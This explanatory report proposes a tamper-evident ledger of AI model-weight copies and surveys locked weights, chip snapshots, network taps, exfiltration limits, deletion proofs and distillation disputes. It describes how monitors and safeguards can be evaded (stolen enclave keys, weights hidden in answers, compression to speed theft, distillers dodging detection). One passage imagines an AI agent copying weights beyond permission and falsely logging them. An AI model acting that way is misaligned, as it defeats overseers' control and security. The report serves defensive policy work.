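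A laboratory that wanted to hide a copy would also have to keep its records consistent with other people's. If it rented storage for the extra copy, the cloud company might list 16 copies where the laboratory listed 15. If it sent the copy to a partner, the partner's staff might register a derivative of a model they had no recorded permission to hold. These contradictions could reveal the copy only if someone compared the records. The Stimson Center found that Finnish, European and international nuclear inspectors did not compare the balances in their databases, so mistakes could go unnoticed for long periods.

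The ledger would be most useful after a leak. Suppose a file appears online whose hash matches a four-bit version of the model that the laboratory registered as a derivative. The ledger lists four stored copies of that version, but the laboratory made two of them after the file appeared, so investigators can start with the access logs at the other two sites instead of questioning everyone who worked with the model. The leak might still have come from somewhere else, because the thief could have taken a 16-bit copy from another site and converted it with the same software. But without the ledger, investigators might spend the first weeks finding out where the copies were.

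## Getting copies recorded without relying on honesty

The employee in the last example kept a copy of a model out of the accounts by telling nobody about it. To prevent this, machines would have to supply the ledger's entries, or unrecorded copies would have to be hard to use or move. Researchers and companies have worked on four methods that could help: locking the weights until someone logs the copy, having chips save evidence of what they run, tapping a data centre's network, and limiting how fast data can leave. Parts of each exist, but nobody appears to have connected any of them to a ledger of models.

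### Locking the weights until someone logs the copy

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. A laboratory could encrypt its weights before sending them anywhere, and give out the key only after the recipient had logged the copy. It would then matter much less how many people copied the encrypted file.

But a recipient with the key could decrypt the weights and copy them. So the key has to go to hardware that will run the model without letting the machine's owner read the weights. Many processors have a protected area for this, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an enclave lets one party (such as a cloud company) run the chip, another (such as Intel) secure it, and another control the data. The enclave can also produce an attestation,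 a signed statement about the software it is running.

When a partner company receives a model, the process could work like this:

1. The partner downloads the encrypted weights.
2. The partner's chips hash the software they have loaded and sign the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The partner adds an entry to the ledger, giving the model's hash, the site and the chips.
4. A key server checks that the attested software is on an approved list, and checks an inclusion proof for the entry.
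5. The key server encrypts the model's key so that only those chips can read it, and sends it to them.
6. The chips decrypt the weights inside the protected area and run the model. The approved software has no function for saving the decrypted weights anywhere else.

Apple already runs a similar system. *Private Cloud Compute* (Apple, 2024) describes the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone accepts only servers whose attested software matches a release in a public, tamper-evident log, and it encrypts each request so that only those servers can read it. Apple also rules out special access for its own staff, even during an outage, and doesn't let anyone load extra software onto a running server. Willison (2024) found these enforceable guarantees the most impressive part of the design.

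Private Cloud Compute shows that a large company can make a log entry a condition for receiving a key. However, it protects users' data from Apple, and its log lists software releases, not copies of models. It also works because every iPhone sends data only to servers running logged software. In a ledger of models, the key server would have to enforce the rule, and its operator could secretly hand out keys without an entry. To prevent this, the parties could split each key between two servers, one run by each side, so that neither could release it alone.

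The lock doesn't restrict the laboratory that trained the model, which has the unencrypted weights from the start. It would do so only if the laboratory also trained the model inside enclaves, with a key that no employee could extract. According to a timeline on the site Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia shipped its first AI chip with such protection in 2023, and in May 2025 Google announced protected clusters of these chips for both training and running models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* put suitable enclaves one to four years away, because nobody knew how well the existing ones would withstand a determined attacker.

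### What physical access does to secure hardware

In October 2025 a team from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology announced TEE.fail, an attack on enclaves that requires physical access to the server. SecurityWeek reported that it exposes secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves, including attestation keys that an attacker could use to undermine Nvidia's protections. Unmitigated Risk puts the cost of the equipment at about $1,000. The same team and another group had already published physical attacks on older Intel servers, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, acknowledges that the new work extends to more recent ones. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

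Someone with a stolen attestation key could make an ordinary computer look like a secure one. The key server would then send it the model's key, and the attacker could decrypt the weights and copy them freely. The ledger would contain a valid entry for the first copy but no record of later ones.

Physical access is less of a concern if the owner of the building is on the laboratory's side. A cloud company can lock its server rooms and film everyone who enters, and remote hackers have no physical access. But a partner company or foreign government that runs its own data centre can open its servers whenever it likes. Locked weights therefore protect well against remote theft and careless staff, but poorly against an owner who wants to cheat.

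### Chips that save snapshots

Even if chips are imperfect witnesses, inspectors might be able to catch owners who tamper with them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed having AI chips keep evidence of what they run, for inspectors to check later:

1. At random times, the chip's firmware (its built-in, low-level software) pauses the chip for a moment.
2. The firmware copies the weights in the chip's memory to storage that the owner controls. A large model takes up many chips, so each chip has only a piece of it.
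3. The firmware hashes the piece. It either keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a central server. If it uses a server, the chip can't resume until the server replies.
4. Inspectors choose some chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the owner has to produce the matching piece of weights and show which declared training run it came from.

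Inspection times have to be random because an owner who knew them could briefly load harmless weights. The inspectors also need a register of chips to choose from.

Shavit wanted to catch forbidden training runs, and accepted that a trained model's weights can be "copied undetectably". But Shavit also noted that chip firmware could snapshot models in use. A ledger could build on this by requiring the chips' owner to name, for each snapshot's hash, a registered model and an entry that allows a copy of it at that site. Inspectors would then split the registered weights the way the owner's chips had split them and check that the hashes match.

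How likely is this to catch a secret copy? In one of Shavit's examples, each chip saves a snapshot once every ten days on average. Suppose someone runs a secret copy on eight chips for one day:

8 chips × 1 day × 0.1 = 0.8 expected snapshots.

The chance that no chip saves a snapshot in a day is e^−0.8, or about 45%. Over 30 days, the chips would save 24 snapshots on average, and the chance of none would be about one in 26 billion. So a secret copy that someone runs for long would almost certainly leave evidence.

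Finding the evidence is harder if it stays on the chips. If the owner has 100,000 chips and inspectors check 1,000 of them, they have about an 8% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of picking at least one of the eight. Shavit calculated that inspectors could police large training runs by checking about 232,000 of the world's ten million chips each year, which would take around 232 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. That sample is large enough because a large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks. A single running copy needs far fewer, so a ledger would need the version in which chips send their hashes to a central server. Neither version would detect a copy that is stored on a drive and never run.

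*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of weight logging as "medium", meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining technical problems in a year if governments cared as much as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The paper describes its assumptions as very optimistic and most of its estimates as low-confidence. Some of the problems are basic. The firmware must identify which part of the memory contains weights, and nobody has a simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and a chipmaker could help an owner cheat by writing firmware that lets the owner turn logging off.

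Shavit expected physical attacks on chips and argued that most would leave damage that inspectors could see. TEE.fail weakens that argument a little, because it uses an add-on device that an owner could presumably remove before the inspectors arrived.

### Network taps for governments that trust no chip

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, has published a design that does not rely on the owner's chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, assumes that the two sides are rival states with the best hackers in the world. Such states are unlikely to agree on a chip that both can trust. Researchers have managed to hide flaws in chips during manufacture without adding any circuits, and these flaws would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades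 trying to build electronics that two nuclear powers would both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

The design therefore puts a piece of glass between the two sides. A fibre splitter sends part of the light in one cable down another. It contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope. If one government inspects another's data centre, the system works like this:

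1. A tap copies all the traffic on the cables in and out of a group of AI servers, and feeds it to a simple device that the inspecting government supplies.
2. The device hashes the traffic in batches, signs the hashes and sends them to the inspecting government. The traffic itself stays in the building.
3. A splitter gives the data centre's owner a copy of everything the device sends. The owner recomputes the hashes to make sure that the device isn't smuggling out secrets.
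4. The owner stores the traffic and keeps a list of what each batch contained.
5. The inspecting government picks batches at random. The owner enters the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre, some from each side and some from a third party.
6. These computers check the hashes, rerun the AI work that supposedly produced the traffic, and compare results. Only a short verdict leaves the building, and only if the computers agree.

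An owner who can't produce traffic to match a hash fails the check. Cankaya intends the system mainly to show what a data centre's chips are doing, but one of the draft's sample treaty rules would have developers commit every checkpoint to an independent body. Those commitments would be close to the first entries in a ledger. Inspectors could then use the taps to help check transfers. If a sampled batch contained part of a registered model, they would look for a matching transfer in the ledger.

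An owner could encrypt a stolen model so that it looked like random data. To address this, Cankaya proposes requiring that inspectors can explain almost everything that leaves the servers by recomputing it from what went in. A terabyte of unexplained data would then be suspicious whatever it contained. Cankaya is unsure how practical this is, because much of the traffic at a data centre has nothing to do with running or training models.

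The number of checks needed depends on the share of traffic that breaks the rules. If that share is p and inspectors make n random checks, the chance of catching at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching an owner who misuses 1% of the traffic. But a single secret transfer is likely to be a much smaller share. Suppose a data centre sends out 100 terabytes a day, and one terabyte of the month's 3,000 is a secret copy of a model. The chance of catching it would be only about 10% with 300 checks, but about 96% with 10,000. The design automates the checks for this reason.

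Taps are an established technology. Cankaya mentions that the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic. The version for rival states still needs engineering and testing by people trying to break it. One missing component is a device with fixed circuits that removes hidden messages from the timing and labelling of network traffic. The two sides would also have to agree in advance how to investigate a failed check, since a hardware fault can look just like cheating.

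Mathematical proofs might one day replace the isolated computers. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) made such proofs in 50 to 206 seconds each for models of one to eight billion parameters.

Taps also monitor only the cables, and someone could carry a model out on a drive. Against a state, Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and what they touch, of the cabling and the outer perimeter, and of any unusual radio or sound signals from the servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers jointly monitored fences and gates highly feasible within two years, and cites the START nuclear treaties as a precedent. But its gates are meant to stop people from removing AI chips, and guards would find it much harder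 to spot a drive in someone's pocket. The report says that it may be easier to confirm that chips are safe from theft than that weights are.

A state could also steal a model, in which case the data centre's owner would want the security to work and would not need foreign inspectors. Rinberg and colleagues use RAND's five security levels for model weights. Level three can probably stop criminal groups and insiders, and level five could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They aim to help data centres get from level three to level four, and to lay some of the groundwork for level five. For treaties, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that states could probably get around both chip-based checks and network taps until researchers make substantial progress. It adds that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology,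 although their effectiveness is uncertain.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

A simpler defence is to make the connection out of the data centre slow. This doesn't record anything, but it gives the owner more time to notice a theft. A one-terabyte model is 8,000,000,000,000 bits:

At 1 gigabit per second: 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

At 10 megabits per second: 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days.

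The limit need not hinder authorised transfers, which are rare enough to send on encrypted drives, as OpenAI did when it took o3 to Los Alamos in briefcases. Alternatively, the data centre could have a second, faster connection that opens only for transfers recorded in the ledger.

The slow connection still has to carry the model's answers to its users. Rinberg and colleagues consider a data centre that sends out about 1,000 gigabytes a day, an average of 93 megabits per second. If thieves controlled the servers and could use all of that traffic, they could take a one-terabyte model in a day. They would have to hide the weights in answers that looked normal, so the researchers tested a way to check whether each answer is one the model would have given. In their best-known result, the check limited thieves to less than 0.5% of the traffic, so the theft would take more than 200 days instead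 of about one.

Such checks can limit this channel but not close it. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) warn in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that small secrets could still get out. This is a problem for encrypted weights because an encryption key is typically only 32 bytes long, and a thief who already had the encrypted file would need to leak only the key.

Thieves can also make the model smaller. In January 2026, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, reported that a thief could compress weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently. A thief can accept a file that needs extra training before it works well, as long as this costs far less than training a new model. For a one-terabyte model, the times would change as follows:

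| Outgoing speed | Full size | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 kilobit per second | 254 years | 16 years | 2.5 years |

Cankaya thinks defenders could reduce leaks through side channels, such as radio signals and power lines, to roughly the level in the last row. At that level, even a heavily compressed model would take years to leak out.

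The evidence for 16-fold compression is reasonable but narrow, and the evidence for 100-fold compression is thin. The 16-fold result comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9% after compression and retraining. The score of a seven-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was compressed to about a tenth of its original size, although the researchers retrained it much less. For the highest compression ratios, Brown and colleagues measured how close the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model were to the originals, but did not test how well the model worked.

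These ratios are also relative to weights stored in 16 bits each. Kimi K3 already uses about four and a half bits per weight, so compressing it to about one bit would make the published file only around four times smaller.

Compression could still decide whether a slow theft succeeds. Brown and colleagues assume a 1.8-trillion-parameter model and a 0.1% chance each day that someone notices the theft. If the service sends its users only text, their assumptions imply a thief would need about 6,000 days to get the full model out and would have about a 1 in 400 chance of finishing unnoticed. With the weights compressed to 1/32 of their size, the theft would take about 188 days and have an 83% chance of success. If the service also sent images, compression would cut the time from about four months to under four days. Limits that look safe for a full-size model may therefore be far too loose for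 a compressed one, especially for services that produce images or video.

Brown and colleagues tried three defences and recommend forensic watermarks most strongly. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress, and a thief could easily undo much of the protection gained by constantly rearranging the weights. The watermark hides a 128-bit message in the weights that records when and where the copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still recover the whole message after brief fine-tuning. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark, which have defeated many model fingerprints in other research.

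A watermark like this could contain the number of the copy's ledger entry, so investigators who found a stolen model could look up where the copy had been and who was responsible for it. However, each marked copy would have its own hash, so the laboratory would have to register every one as a separate derivative.

### Showing that a copy is gone

Holders also have to log deletions, and falsely reporting one is an easy way to hide a copy. When its licence for a model ended, a company could report that it had erased the model but keep a backup.

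If all the copies are encrypted, the company can destroy the key instead of hunting for every file. Without the key, even forgotten backups are useless. A secure device that created the key and never exported it could sign a statement that the key had been erased. Inspectors would have to trust the device and need good evidence that nobody had saved the key elsewhere or kept decrypted weights. A key is much easier to hide than a model, since someone could write its 32 bytes on a slip of paper.

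Destroying the key doesn't remove weights that a machine has already decrypted. Cankaya describes a way to check for these by leaving no room for them:

1. The inspectors establish how much memory and storage the machine has.
2. They fill all of it with random data, which the owner can't compress.
3. They ask for randomly chosen pieces of the data and allow very little time for each answer.

Suppose a machine with ten terabytes of space still holds a one-terabyte model. It must have discarded a tenth of the random data to make room, so each question has a 10% chance of being about missing data. The chance of answering 100 questions correctly is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.

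The time limit stops the machine from fetching the missing data from elsewhere. Reading from its own memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, while getting data from a nearby server takes one or two microseconds. Inspectors could also unplug the network. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives hours. The engineering firm Amodo Design has started experiments, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a test over a network can tell one server's memory from another's. Drives may also have hidden spare capacity that the random data doesn't reach, so it may be simpler to shred the drives while both sides watch.

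A successful test shows that this machine no longer holds the model, but someone may have copied it beforehand. How much a deletion entry proves therefore depends on how the company handled the model from the start. If the weights were only ever decrypted inside secure hardware, in a building that inspectors monitored, destroying the key and wiping the machines would be strong evidence that the company no longer had the model. If its engineers had worked with the unencrypted files for a year, inspectors would mostly have to take the company's word that no copies remained.

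## What a ledger would miss

Even a ledger backed by locked weights, chip snapshots and network taps could miss much of the spread of AI. How much each gap matters depends on who causes it, since a laboratory that forgets a backup is less worrying than a spy who steals one. The table assumes a basic ledger with two signatures on every transfer, regular stocktaking and independent witnesses.

| Who causes the gap | What the ledger would do | What would narrow the gap |
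|---|---|---|
| A careless developer, who forgets a backup or uploads the wrong file | Detect some forgotten copies at stocktaking. Prevent some mistaken uploads, if public sites check files against registered hashes | Storage systems that write their own entries |
| A dishonest developer, who keeps a copy off the books | Miss it. Help prove the deception if someone finds the copy | Chip snapshots, network taps, protection for whistleblowers |
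| An insider, who takes a copy | Miss the copying. Help trace the copy if it turns up | Weights that only approved chips can decrypt, and a different mark in each copy |
| An outside thief | Miss the theft, unless the thief removes a recorded copy. Help trace the copy if it turns up | Better security and slow outgoing connections |
| A state outside the scheme | Miss whatever the state does with its own models. Help identify a registered model that it stole | Tracking AI chips, and intelligence work |
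| A log operator who helps a cheat | Detect deleted entries and, with honest witnesses, split views. Miss events that nobody submits | Witnesses from rival parties, and a second log |
| An AI agent acting without permission | Miss copies that the agent makes outside the logged systems. Help trace them later | Storage systems that write their own entries, and agents that can't sign entries or export weights |

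Only one row of the table lists prevention. A ledger is a record, so it can stop an event only if someone checks the record before allowing the event.

A fast thief could also steal a model and be gone long before the next inventory of copies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who used its Claude models. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took more than a terabyte of data, including identity numbers and payment-card records. A large model's weights take up about as much space.

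An insider may take something the ledger doesn't list. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. If an engineer takes designs and code but no copy of the model, the ledger's record of where each copy is stays correct and doesn't reveal the theft.

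An AI agent that copied a model without permission would resemble an insider, because it would probably be using access that someone had given it. It might not be trying to hide the copy. An agent instructed to protect its work could back up a folder that happens to contain weights, and a storage system that writes ledger entries automatically would record the new copy. It would be worse if the agent could also use the laboratory's signing key, because it could then log the copy as something harmless. The parties would have to decide in advance who counts as the holder of a copy that an agent leaves on a rented server. Since an agent can't pay a fine, the obvious choice is the organisation that ran it.

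### Copies outside the boundary

A ledger covers the sites its members declare, from the day it starts. It leaves out undeclared sites, holders who never joined, and earlier copies that nobody listed. When a laboratory joined, it would declare every copy it knew of. If a drive containing a copy had gone missing a year before, it would not be on that list, and no later stocktaking would show that it was gone.

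The best-known leak of model weights is that of Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Meta gave the model to people who applied for it, and considered requests case by case. According to ITPro's *Calls for AI models to be stored on Bitcoin gain traction*, the model leaked in early March and soon spread through the message board 4chan and BitTorrent, a system in which people download files from one another. The smallest of LLaMA's four versions had 7 billion parameters and the largest had 65 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, and people could run it on a single consumer graphics card.

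Suppose Meta had kept a ledger from the start, with a signed receipt from every approved applicant. Anyone could then have confirmed that unaltered leaked files were genuine by comparing their hashes with the ledger. Meta would also have had a list of suspects, though it presumably already had one from the applications. Without a different mark in each copy, neither list would have shown whose copy had leaked.

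The ledger would also have gained some honest entries after the leak. Stanford researchers built a model called Alpaca on the smallest LLaMA, and the university would probably have registered it as a derivative. But people who downloaded the leaked model from strangers would not have signed receipts for it. If every holder had passed the model to one new person a day, a single leaked copy would have become more than a million in 20 days (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), with no new entries in the ledger.

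Some people wanted to use a tamper-evident record to spread the model. On 23 March a developer posted instructions for writing links to the leaked files into the Bitcoin blockchain for $10 to $20. The links identify files by their hashes rather than by their location, so they work as long as someone is sharing the files. ITPro noted that there would be no way to identify which malicious users had obtained the model.

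### Distillation

The LLaMA leak at least left a file that investigators could hash. In distillation, the original weights never leave their owner's servers. The process usually goes something like this:

1. A developer writes a large number of prompts, or has a program write them.
2. The developer sends the prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers.
3. The developer trains its own model to give similar answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning.
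4. The developer improves the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well.

A ledger could record the teacher if the developer declared it, and some developers do. DeepSeek stated in its published documents that it used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). A ledger would need separate fields for each model's parent, which supplied its starting weights, and its teacher, which supplied the answers it was trained on. Inspectors could check the parent by comparing weights, but they would mostly have to take the developer's word for the teacher.

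The disputes are about distillation that developers don't declare. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. In it, the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this wording alleges that the government knew about the campaigns, not that it directed them.

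The advisory names specific models, but its dates are imprecise. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. It also says the models Moonshot distilled include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download.

Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) covered three companies in February. In June, Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter that accused a fourth:

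| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Included above |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

By September, Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven laboratories based in China, including one at the electronics company Xiaomi, as ThePrint reported.

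The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba ran from 22 April to 5 June, or 45 days. That makes the average use of each account surprisingly low:

28,800,000 exchanges ÷ 45 days ÷ 25,000 accounts ≈ 26 exchanges a day.

A programmer could easily send that many. Limits on outgoing data wouldn't help much either. If each exchange were 1,000 tokens, at four bytes per token, the whole campaign would have moved about 115 gigabytes, or roughly 2.6 gigabytes a day. Rinberg and colleagues assumed 1,000 gigabytes a day for a data centre serving a model. Their check for stolen weights would find nothing wrong, because the model really would have given every answer.

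### How providers detect distillation

Providers therefore look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic describes huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill, sent with coordinated timing from accounts that share payment methods. It linked the accounts to companies through IP addresses and request metadata, and sometimes through other providers that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. In MiniMax's case, nearly half the traffic switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

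The companies' methods make this harder. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so distillers buy it from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The US agencies also describe software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. They advise providers to share information and to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

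They also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way to know. Distillers might also notice if a provider altered answers too crudely, since the advisory reports that they test answers for signs of such defences.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because the accuser holds most of the evidence. A tamper-evident log could help a little. If a provider committed to its traffic records each day, it could later open the relevant ones to a neutral inspector, who would know that the provider hadn't written them after the dispute began. The inspector would still have to judge whether the records were accurate and whether they identified the right company.

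The six companies did not answer The Next Web's requests for comment on the advisory. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as "a common practice", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The ministry had already responded similarly over Moonshot's Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation of that earlier statement, summarises it as flatly denying that Chinese companies had distilled US models and arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. The denial and the argument could both be true, since companies routinely distil their own models. Anthropic's head of threat research, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that Anthropic does so too.

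### How much capability distillation passes on

The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, but Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had argued in April that developers who rely on it should have little confidence in the resulting models. The two views don't strictly contradict each other, but a government deciding how much effort to put into stopping distillation would want to know which is more accurate.

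Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the effect varies widely. In February, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* concluded that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model, but that Moonshot and MiniMax had used Claude much more broadly. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that a teacher's answers are most useful when a model is entering a new field, such as difficult physics problems. Training on those answers is only step 3 in the list above, and most of the work comes afterwards.

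That argument doesn't cover everything Anthropic reported. In some requests, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and Anthropic says distillers may also use a model to generate tens of thousands of tasks for that stage. A strong teacher can therefore also help with step 4. How much it helps is still unclear, and counting exchanges won't show this, because a model may learn more from a few thousand well-chosen examples than from millions of repetitive ones.

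The disagreement is sharpest over Kimi K3. The advisory alleges that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have any effect. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Xian dated Fable 5 to 1 July, but Anthropic had launched it on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. That is very little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it might be enough to add new data to the last stages of training. Anthropic does mention one case of illicit distillation that involved a Fable or Mythos model, so someone was at least trying. Training K3 with and without the disputed data would test the allegation directly, but only Moonshot could do that.

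People can also use a model's capabilities without copying or distilling it. According to 林, Anthropic accused Moonshot in September of sending nearly 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude through 5,380 accounts in ten days, and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic said Moonshot also kept some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot declined to comment. If the accusation is right, people who thought they were using a Chinese model were using an American one, and a complete ledger would not have revealed this because every copy of Claude was where it was supposed to be.

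### Models that nobody copied

A developer can also match an existing model's capabilities by training its own model with its own data and chips. If the developer belongs to the scheme, the ledger records the new model as a creation with no parent; otherwise, it records nothing. In both cases, the ledger correctly shows that nobody copied the existing model, even though another developer now has the same capabilities.

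Estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up depend on what people measure. Mozilla puts the average lag at about 4.4 months, but by some scores the gap has been smaller. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* put K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5, which was about five weeks older. Three days after K3 appeared, Alibaba introduced an early version of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, claimed that it trailed only Fable 5, and promised to publish the weights.

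Test scores probably make the gap look too small. Moonshot acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best American models, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Some critics suspected that Chinese developers were training their models to do well on the tests. These comparisons also date from July, and the leading closed models have improved since.

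For a ledger, the lag should run from the day a model is created, not from its release. If a laboratory uses a new model privately for three months and competitors match it 4.4 months after release, the ledger would track something unavailable elsewhere for 7.4 months. Inspectors who count copies once a year might miss that period entirely. They would need to visit every month or two, at least for the newest models.

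A ledger of copies also can't distinguish independent training from distillation, since neither involves copying weights. Dated checkpoints could help a company falsely accused of copying, and they might help make this distinction too.

If Moonshot had logged K3's checkpoints, a neutral inspector could test one from before 9 June. A checkpoint that was already nearly as good as the finished model would show that K3 gained little from Fable 5. That result wouldn't clear Moonshot of distilling older Claude models, which the advisory also alleges. A company has no reason to log its checkpoints unless it expects to need them or a law requires it.

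### False entries

A tamper-evident log also preserves false entries. A developer could register a derivative of someone else's model as its own work, or name a recipient that was a front for another company. Requiring the recipient's signature as well doesn't help if the front company signs.

The distillation cases show that identity checks can fail at scale. Anthropic closed Claude to China, yet tens of thousands of accounts got through, and most of the 5,380 in the September case appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. A ledger of closely held models would have perhaps dozens of names to check instead of millions, so inspectors could visit each recipient and find out who owned it. If they didn't, the recipient field would be little more reliable than the details on the Claude accounts.

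A thief who steals an honest company's signing key can also make false entries in its name, which would look genuine until someone noticed the theft. In one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, attackers stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks, according to Anthropic. A laboratory can protect itself by keeping its signing key in a secure device and checking the log for entries it didn't make.

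Valid proofs may make false entries more convincing. An official who sees a valid inclusion proof may conclude that the copy is at the recorded location, when the proof shows only that the entry is in the log. To make this mistake less likely, each entry could include its basis: the holder's word, the other party's signature, a chip's attestation or an inspector's visit. A government reading that a laboratory had 15 copies could then see that inspectors had checked, say, six of them.

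### Careless and law-abiding holders

Supporters of a ledger can reply that it doesn't have to catch everyone. Most copies of closed models belong to companies that broadly follow the law, and these copies can still leak without a foreign intelligence service stealing them. LLaMA leaked after Meta gave it to approved applicants, and an employee of an early customer leaked the Mistral model known as Miqu.

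Every extra site adds to the risk. Suppose each site that stores a model has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others:

With 50 sites: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

With 10 sites: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%.

If each site holding a copy carried an independent 1% risk, a laboratory that discovered it had copies at 50 sites and needed only 10 could cut its total risk by about three quarters. The 1% is made up, but having fewer sites would reduce the risk at any plausible figure. A good internal inventory would give the laboratory the same information, though, so sharing the ledger adds value only if some laboratories wouldn't keep a good inventory unless others could check it.

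The objection is that law-abiding holders are not the ones who matter most. One copy held by a hostile government, or by a developer that is hiding it, could do more harm than hundreds at companies with nothing to hide. Law-abiding holders would also bear nearly all the cost of keeping records. And a ledger whose entries balance might reassure officials who should be looking for copies outside it.

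Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses. A ledger could be quite useful to a government that mainly fears leaks from its own companies, because the likely culprits are careless employees and customers with weak security. It would be of little use on its own to two rival governments, each worried that the other is hiding a model. They would need chip snapshots, network taps or informants to find the hidden copies. An inspector who read a model's hash off a chip would then need the ledger's list of declared copies to tell whether the model was supposed to be there.

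## Who would run the ledger, who could read it and what law would require it

Somebody has to keep the ledger so that inspectors can look up declared copies, and laboratories will report their copies only if they trust the keeper or the law compels them. A laboratory wants as few people as possible to know where its weights are, while a government that has signed a treaty wants to be sure that its treaty partner isn't altering the ledger.

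### Four possible operators

| Operator | What it could hide | What it could abuse |
|---|---|---|
| A national regulator | Copies that its own government holds | Its view of every laboratory's partners and sites |
| Several states, each with a log that the others witness | Copies that a state never enters in its own log | Its right to see some of the other side's entries, as a source of intelligence |
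| An industry body | Leaks that would embarrass its members | Members' commercial data, and the power to keep out newcomers |
| An open public log | Very little of what people submit | Little, though anyone could study the timing of entries |

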